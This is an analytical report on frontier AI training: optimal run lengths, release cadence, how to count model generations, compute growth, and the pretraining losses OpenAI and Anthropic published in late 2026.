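Anson Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the rest. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. However, developers have also replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text. Gains from better data could make waiting worthwhile in much the same way as better algorithms, so the formula should include them.

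The table below compares the run lengths that these rates imply, assuming that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and the budget stays constant. Epoch AI published the 8.6-month figure, and the others come from applying its formula to different rates.

| Progress in training efficiency per year | Source of the rate | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10.9 months |
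| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2025 | 8.6 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 4.6 months |

Widely different estimates of the rate of progress give more similar run lengths, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. All four run lengths are under a year but longer than most frontier runs on record.

### Whether developers follow the calculation

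The formula describes what a developer should do to get the most compute for its money. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, tested whether developers do this. It came out of a programme in which Epoch AI researchers mentored Harvard students. Of the 746 training runs it took from Epoch AI's datasets, only 95 had enough information for most of the tests, mainly because developers had not reported how long the others took.

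The longest of these runs, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded only the tightest of the post's four limits, 5.4 months. That limit accounted for better hardware, better methods and growing budgets, and used a newer rate of algorithmic progress than the 2022 calculation. The run would also have exceeded the 5.7-month limit implied by sixfold progress, although methods may have been improving at a different rate in 2019.

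The evidence about developers' behaviour gave much less support to the idea that they were delaying runs to get better chips. The average run used a chip that had come out about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers who were waiting for better chips should have been using new ones. Shorter runs should also have had better hardware, since their developers would have waited longer before buying. The post found no such relationship, either in the whole dataset or within individual years, except for 2016, which had only four runs.

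It also found that longer runs got much more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the post counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run, even if the developer went on using them afterwards. A one-week run therefore looks very expensive, although the developer may have used the same chips for fifty other runs that year.

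The post's results were similar when limited to runs of more than 100 hours or more than 10²⁰ FLOP. But the leaked figure for GPT-4 is about 200,000 times that compute threshold, so many of these larger runs were still tiny by frontier standards. A company training a frontier model has far more reason to plan its hardware purchases than a small research group does.

Members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, wrote in a post that they and others did not generally optimise for compute per dollar or think much about delaying training. Hardware improves in large jumps that are hard to predict. They estimated that new chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually use the same chips. They were more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that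 it would not do so in the future.

In a later comment, a member of Epoch AI agreed that other factors matter in practice. As the commenter understood it, developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The commenter still expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

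The limit can hold even if nobody uses the formula. A developer that is worried about competitors or needs its chips for experiments will stop sooner than one that cares only about compute per dollar. Other constraints can favor longer runs. The calculation assumes that a developer can make up for a shorter run by using more chips, but it may be unable to buy enough of them or to use them efficiently together. If it has a fixed set of chips and no prospect of better ones, only improving methods give it a reason to delay the start of a run. If methods improve threefold a year, its best run would last 10.9 months instead of 8.6.

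The formula also shows how much effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as well as hardware, a developer loses by choosing a different length. If x is the actual length divided by the best one, the run gets x·e^(1−x) times the maximum effective compute for the same budget and deadline. With a best length of 8.6 months, a three-month run gets about 67% of the maximum and a twelve-month run gets 94%. With a best length of 5.7 months, the three-month run gets 84% and the twelve-month run 70%.

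This helps explain why actual runs can be so much shorter than the limit. A developer that gives up a third of its effective compute can start more than five months later and use existing chips for research or product work in the meantime. The limit is also fairly soft. At threefold progress, a developer has little reason to avoid a year-long run on efficiency grounds, so competition and the need for chips probably matter more.

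### Faster progress allows more runs

The best length is 1/g, so it halves when the growth rate g doubles. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year shortens the best run from 8.6 to 5.7 months. A developer doing such runs back to back could complete about 2.1 a year instead of 1.4.

The step between runs would stay the same size, because effective compute per dollar grows by a factor of e over a period of 1/g, whatever the value of g. Each new run would therefore have about 2.7 times the effective compute of the last for the same money. A hundredfold increase would take between four and five such steps, or about 3.3 years at threefold progress and 2.2 years at sixfold. Growing budgets would make each step bigger.

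Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens to the length of training runs if AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. When a new method doubles training efficiency, a developer can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. It would take a sixth doubling to halve training time as well, so that the whole cycle ran twice as fast.

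Retraining slows progress more if progress speeds up before developers have shortened their runs. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, efficiency would go to infinity in about five months if developers could apply improvements without retraining. If they had to retrain, it would take 16 months with a first run of 100 days, or 10 months with a first run of 30 days. The model is deliberately crude, and nothing else in it limits progress, but it shows how a long run can delay the next improvement.

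Shorter runs alone would do little to speed up releases. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that a typical frontier run took about three months, while frontier releases came one to two years apart.

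## How often does a new generation arrive, and how many have there been?

By 2026, developers were releasing new models every few weeks, even though a frontier training run takes months. Between 1 January and 22 September, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI released six, according to Sullivan (2026) of the magazine Fast Company. Together, that is one every 19 days on average. But many of these models are cheaper or retuned versions of earlier ones. Whole-number versions such as GPT-6 arrive about once a year, and a hundredfold increase in training compute takes around three years at best.

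### Releases are speeding up more than new flagships

Anthropic's average interval between flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days between July and 22 September. OpenAI's rose from 46 days to 51. These averages come from very few models. The later period lasted only 84 days, so Anthropic's figure is based on about three gaps between releases and OpenAI's on only one or two. Sullivan also found that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either company.

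The launches of 22 September show why the two rates differ, since they added three new models but none was a clear advance on its maker's best. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models that carry over the advances in GPT-6 Astra, 19 days after Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says matches the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

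A chart that spread on X that day counted every major model from the two companies since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) puts the total at 44, including Sol and Luna. The average interval fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. The chart's numbers don't support his prediction. The interval halved twice in three years, and at that pace it would take about six more years to fall from 18 days to one.

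Companies have commercial reasons to release often. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that laboratories time their releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. AI may also be speeding up the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August, though these shares don't measure how much sooner a model is ready. OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

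A stricter count includes only models that beat all earlier ones. In Epoch AI's data for the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight reasoning models each set a new high, from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, or one about every 44 days. Even this count includes some very small gains. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, although the uncertainty in its score was more than a point in either direction.

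### Several releases can share one base model

Developers can release models this often partly because they can apply new post-training to an old base model, which is much quicker than pretraining a new one. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published pretraining losses for successive Claude models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, even though each was more capable than the last. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had similar losses to one another. The simplest explanation is that each company built its three models on one base, so the six releases represent two base models. This isn't certain, because two different bases can have the same loss.

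The GPT-5 series is harder to divide into generations. *GPT-5.5 Released*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, claims that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 were all post-training updates on one base and that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. But thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining losses started improving again with GPT-5.3. Either GPT-5.3 had a new base, or OpenAI had continued pretraining the old one. With continued pretraining, there is no obvious point at which an old base becomes a new one. OpenAI has not said which it was, and its president, Greg Brockman, would not tell Stratechery whether Astra was a new pretraining run.

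Developers also train the next base model while they are still selling models built on the last one. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks the model, estimates that OpenAI pretrained Astra from about January to July 2026. During those months, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. If the estimate is right, OpenAI released a stronger model every month or two during a training run that lasted about half a year. The run's estimated length is closer to the seven months that Epoch AI's trend implies for that date than to the 90 to 120 days that Infobae gave.

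### What sets the pace of a large step in compute

Counting generations by training compute gives the slowest cadence. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number version until GPT-5. The actual multiple varied. Transformer equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs, which puts GPT-2 at about 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 300 times as much as GPT-2. The leaked figure for GPT-4 is about 67 times GPT-3's.

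If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln g years, and a tenfold increase takes half as long.

| Growth in training compute per year | Time for a tenfold step | Time for a hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75-fold | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 4.2-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

Epoch AI estimates actual growth at four- to fivefold a year. Josh You, a data analyst there, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require tenfold growth a year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought every three years might be feasible.

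The reason is that a hundredfold step over 3.2 years requires about 5.5 times as many chips, each about three times as fast, running for about four times as long, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute. (Better utilisation and rounding account for the rest.) Run length can't keep growing like this if it is close to its economic limit. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.75-fold a year, and the step would take 4.6 years instead of 3.2.

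Faster chips also take years to reach data centres in large numbers. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov, a forum commenter, expects in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that customers will have installed only a fraction of the eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029.

In 2025, OpenAI could not train a model with 100 times the compute used for GPT-4. By one estimate, that would have taken 800,000 of the H100 chips then in common use, running for months, when OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips of all kinds. An estimated 44% of its compute went to serving users. Only xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was thought to be big enough to do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at one site. Other companies would have had to spread the run over several data centres, which is less efficient.

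### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Epoch AI believes it used less because post-training had come to offer much more improvement per unit of compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then found reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as helpful as tripling pretraining compute.

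Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million. A developer could instead use the new techniques to save money. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would have been enough.

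According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it had too little time. Post-training on this scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch AI also suspects that GPT-4.5 started out as an attempt at GPT-5. If so, the exception to the hundredfold rule is partly due to how OpenAI named its models.

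OpenAI has not published the compute used for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so this account is an outside reconstruction. It covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, because its annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be short-lived. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling post-training compute from there would double the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

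The forecast was probably right. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra a year later, credited large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and called the training run its largest yet. If "largest" refers to compute, Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, and it may have meant the number of chips.

Astra did not restore the hundredfold pattern, though. Its cluster had about four times as many chips as GPT-4's, and each was about eight times as fast, so at the same utilisation it could do about 32 times as much training per day. Even six months on 100,000 of those chips at 40% utilisation would come to only 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 74 times GPT-4's compute. Two steps of 100 times each would have put GPT-6 at 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute may not be far off, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips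 online for the next stage. If those chips are as fast as Astra's, a run as long as GPT-4's would use about 128 times GPT-4's compute.

### Frontier models that use surprisingly little compute

Anthropic has moved up the compute scale even more slowly. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That threshold is less than five times the leaked figure for GPT-4, which finished training four years earlier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said these models include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Anthropic has not said which models, if any, were exceptions or how large they were.

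An earlier statement from Anthropic is consistent with this. According to a note by the programmer Willison (2025), the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. If it cost $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, training took 15 million chip-hours. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the leaked figure for GPT-4.

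McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. The growth rates above depend partly on outside estimates, so if those are too high for recent models across the industry, compute has grown more slowly than fourfold a year, and a hundredfold step takes longer than three years. Anthropic may be a special case, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see their data.

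Epoch AI had noticed something similar at OpenAI and elsewhere. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 56. This happened because the models with the most compute were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors. The compute used in the largest training runs can therefore grow quickly while the compute used to train the most capable models barely increases.

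### Counting the generations

The table below applies each rule to models released since ChatGPT and to a series that starts with GPT-3. Each count includes the first model in the series, so the number of gains to compare is one less than the count.

| Rule | Since ChatGPT (November 2022) | Starting at GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number GPT versions | 3 (GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6) | 4 |
| Levels of compute roughly 100 times apart, OpenAI | 1, perhaps 2 | 2, perhaps 3 |
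| Levels of compute roughly 10 times apart, OpenAI | 2, perhaps 3 | 4, perhaps 5 |
| New base models, OpenAI | At least 4, perhaps 8 | At least 5, perhaps 10 |
| New training methods | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| All major releases, OpenAI and Anthropic | 44 by 22 September 2026 | Slightly more |

The compute rows rely on the leaked figure for GPT-4 and on estimates for Astra. At 40% utilisation, Astra's cluster would pass ten times GPT-4's compute in about 24 days, so OpenAI has almost certainly reached that level. The higher counts assume that Astra's run lasted six months and used about 74 times GPT-4's compute. That would be slightly bigger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the table counts as a hundredfold increase.

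There have been at least four base models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and one or more from 2026. GPT-4o counts because OpenAI changed how the model splits text into tokens, which normally means pretraining a new base. The count rises to eight if GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 each have their own base, which is possible but unconfirmed.

The count of training methods follows OpenAI's division between scaled-up unsupervised learning and reasoning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI introduced between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, could count as a third. More models have been released since September. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol launched in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, and Anthropic has added Claude Fable 5.2.

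The starting point matters most for hundredfold steps in compute. Since ChatGPT there has been at most one step of roughly that size, from GPT-4 to Astra, and one step is not enough to tell whether the gains are shrinking. Starting with GPT-3 adds the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, giving at most two gains to compare. People disappointed by GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 often had that earlier step in mind, although neither model had a comparable increase in compute over GPT-4.

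The count also depends on whether a generation is dated from the end of training or from release. Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Anthropic finished the first Claude in 2022 and released it in 2023, according to tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025). Only two whole-number GPT versions have finished training since ChatGPT launched.

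Including Anthropic's and Google's models makes the list longer:

| Line | Whole-number versions released since ChatGPT | A recent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 (March 2023), 5 (August 2025), 6 (September 2026) | 13 months, from 5 to 6 |
| Claude | 1 and 2 (2023), 3 (2024), 4 (May 2025), 5 (June 2026) | 13 months, from 4 to 5 |
| Gemini | 1 (December 2023), 2 (December 2024), 3 (November 2025), 4 (2026) | 11 months, from 2 to 3 |

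That makes 12 versions in four years, and all three companies now release a new whole-numbered version about once a year. OpenAI used to take more than twice as long, with 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, each new number no longer means a hundredfold increase in compute.

The numbers after the decimal point are even less consistent. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, three weeks after 3.7 Flash, making it the third Flash model in six weeks, according to Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*. The Claude 4 generation had at least eight releases. Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche* lists seven of them between May 2025 and February 2026, ending with Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 followed in May.

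### Why twelve generations are not twelve independent tests

If one company's models stopped improving while its competitors' kept improving, the cause would probably lie within that company. If all three companies slowed down together, the cause might be a limit of the technology, but it might also be a delayed chip or a power shortage. The companies depend on many of the same things, so their results tend to rise and fall together.

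Hardware is the most obvious example. Companies that wait for the same chip can scale up only when it arrives. They also rent hardware from one another. thezvi reported in *AI #167* that Anthropic leased Colossus 1 in spring 2026 from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI were each developing a much stronger model, called Mythos and Spud respectively. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that pretraining had been scaled up or improved. If new hardware made that possible for both companies, the two models are largely one piece of evidence. Anthropic credited human research for Mythos's gains but kept the details private.

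Methods spread quickly too. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in September 2024, and by February 2025 Anthropic had added a similar ability to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both lines improved sharply, but they had the same idea to thank for it. Some companies share tools as well. Microsoft's MAI-2 splits text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its private evaluation data. (This does have an advantage, because it makes their losses directly comparable.)

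Successive models from one company are even more closely linked, because they often share a base and older models help train newer ones. OpenAI told Axios and other news outlets that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Epoch AI points out that a large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, which makes it unclear whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

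Statistics has a simple formula for how much this kind of overlap matters. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent observations:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here, ρ would describe how strongly models tend to beat or miss the trend together. No one has established its value, so the values below are only examples.

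| Correlation ρ | Effective number for 12 versions | Effective number for 44 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 12 models to 44 adds almost no information, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only two independent models. The correlation varies between pairs of models, and is presumably very high between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol and lower between Astra and a Claude model. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but it shows why a long list of releases can contain little more information than a short one.

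### Models that never came out

The public list also leaves out models that developers trained but did not release. In 2024, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, by the end of the year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported at the time that the timetable had slipped, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all disappointed by recent large training runs. SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well and scaled as expected, but that Anthropic used it to generate training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers.

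Understanding AI argued that both accounts could be true. If Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have charged a lot for it, just as OpenAI had begun charging $200 a month for the most powerful version of o1. This is a reasonable argument, but it shows only that the model wasn't good enough to justify its running costs. The model could still have been as good as the scaling law predicted.

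If developers tend to drop disappointing models, the public record makes progress look steadier than it was. By 2026, however, they were also holding models back for being too capable, and such delays make progress look slower than it was. In the spring, Anthropic was keeping Mythos, which was larger than any Opus model, for internal use until it was ready, according to thezvi's *AI #162*. The White House later blocked a plan to give more organisations access to it. In June, days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were released, the government used export controls to shut them down, according to thezvi's *AI #173*.

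A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its capability. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A plot of only the released models shows a single step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, even though OpenAI trained another model in between.

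## What do the laboratories' own loss records show from one generation to the next?

Developers of frontier models rarely publish their pretraining losses, so for a long time outsiders had to judge pretraining by the finished models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published losses for its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published losses for its own models on 4 December. The two companies were debating whether developers should use loss to set shared limits on AI development.

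OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a lower result for GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI's products still improved a great deal during the flat years, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL), which the loss figures don't include.

### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI measured how well each base model predicts the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, chose this test because the company relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The series leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI considers their performance on code a poor guide to general ability, given what they trained on.

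| Model | Release | Loss (log-perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
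| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

The values with three decimal places come from press accounts of Anthropic's reply, mainly 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The approximate positions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from thezvi, who read them off OpenAI's graph.

The value for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a comparison by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same code, which Suleyman placed in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft has therefore also got well below the level where OpenAI's models had stayed for years. This evidence is only partly independent, because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and uses the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

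If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. It was only 41% for o3, two years after GPT-4, but reached 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two connected straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR estimates the speed-up at about four to ten times. At the faster rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, roughly the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

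The multiple is large partly because the earlier rate was low. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, or 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is less than three times that average.

### The flat years contain few attempts to improve pretraining

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably share one base model, perhaps with a little extra pretraining for o3. If so, their three points on OpenAI's graph represent one result, and the company did not try and fail to lower its loss as many times between 2023 and 2025 as the graph suggests.

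GPT-4.5 was the clearest attempt to improve pretraining by scaling it up, and its loss was about 0.03 lower than GPT-4's. OpenAI then returned to a smaller model for GPT-5, and a scaling law predicts a higher loss when compute falls. GPT-5.2's higher loss is therefore not evidence that scaling had stopped working, especially if GPT-5.2 used the same base model as GPT-5.

Matching an old model's loss with a smaller model is also progress, because the smaller model costs less to train and run. In Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had a loss of 0.279 in June 2024, lower than the 0.295 that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the previous family, had four months earlier. In late 2024, Understanding AI noted that developers were releasing surprisingly strong small models instead of dramatically better large ones. The losses show that at Anthropic, some of this strength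 came from better pretraining.

The published losses can't show whether returns per unit of compute were shrinking, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used to train each base model.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell in 2026

OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term research and compute and less to automation, though Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He gives no numbers for how much each factor contributed, so this is the company's own judgement.

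gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar view from public information. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods it had accumulated to compute that had also been growing.

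gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If a large run takes three or four months, that leaves time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is shown to be better, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

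If gw is right, much of the 2026 fall in loss is progress that OpenAI would otherwise have made gradually since 2023, and the rate should slow once the company has used up its backlog. If AI is doing more of the research, the rate could hold or increase. The losses published so far fit both explanations, because either would produce a steep fall in 2026.

### Anthropic's loss fell more evenly

Replying to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table below shows these losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A dash means the press accounts give no score. One account, from 机器之心, dates Fable 5.2 to September in one place, but Anthropic released it on 9 November.

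| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
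| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Claude is better at predicting text.

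The change in Anthropic's loss curve appears milder than the sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes for 2026. Loss fell by 0.063 in about three years from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year, and then by 0.013 in seven months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or 0.022 a year. If the break is placed at Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, loss fell by 0.017 a year before it and 0.025 a year after.

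Including the internal models makes the recent fall look faster. With the best of them included, the rate since Mythos Preview is about 0.043 a year, twice the earlier rate. But this comparison mixes two kinds of date, since most of the older models are dated by their release, and Anthropic had presumably finished training them some time before. METR avoided this problem with OpenAI's data by leaving the unreleased model out of its fit.

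Anthropic's loss therefore fell at most about twice as fast in 2026 as before, while OpenAI's fell roughly seven times as fast. This difference supports gw's explanation that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and was catching up. If AI assistance or new hardware had suddenly transformed pretraining everywhere, Anthropic's rate of improvement should have increased about as much as OpenAI's.

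### Models improved while their loss stood still

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because RL can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's models are the best example. The table compares four of them with GPT-4o.

| Model | Change in loss from GPT-4o | Change in AECI from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | +10 |
| o1 | 0 | +15.5 |
| o3 | −0.002 | +22 |
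| GPT-6.2 Astra | −0.143 | +49.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's pretraining barely changed, but the company put far more into RL, which taught the models to reason in writing before answering. AECI rose from 127 to 149. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had the same loss, but AECI rose by 10.5 points from the first to the last, over eight months.

GPT-4.5 had better pretraining but not this kind of reasoning. It scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o, so the lower loss probably brought a real improvement, though OpenAI may also have improved the rest of its post-training in the nine months between them. But o1 had already reached 142.5 on a base model with a higher loss. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing largely because OpenAI had by then found a cheaper way to improve its models.

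Loss is still informative about capability. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Faisal says Kaplan treats it as setting a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A base model with a low loss will be fairly capable even with modest post-training. How much more capable it can become depends on RL, so a model with a higher loss can overtake it. For example, Anthropic's internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower on AECI.

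For the AECI scores, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which favours Claude. The index covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to a web profile of Epoch AI. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the scores Epoch AI publishes.

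The two indexes agree closely on older models. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and their AECI scores are 127 and 130. For Claude Fable 5, however, Epoch AI's public score is 162.5, more than seven points below Anthropic's.

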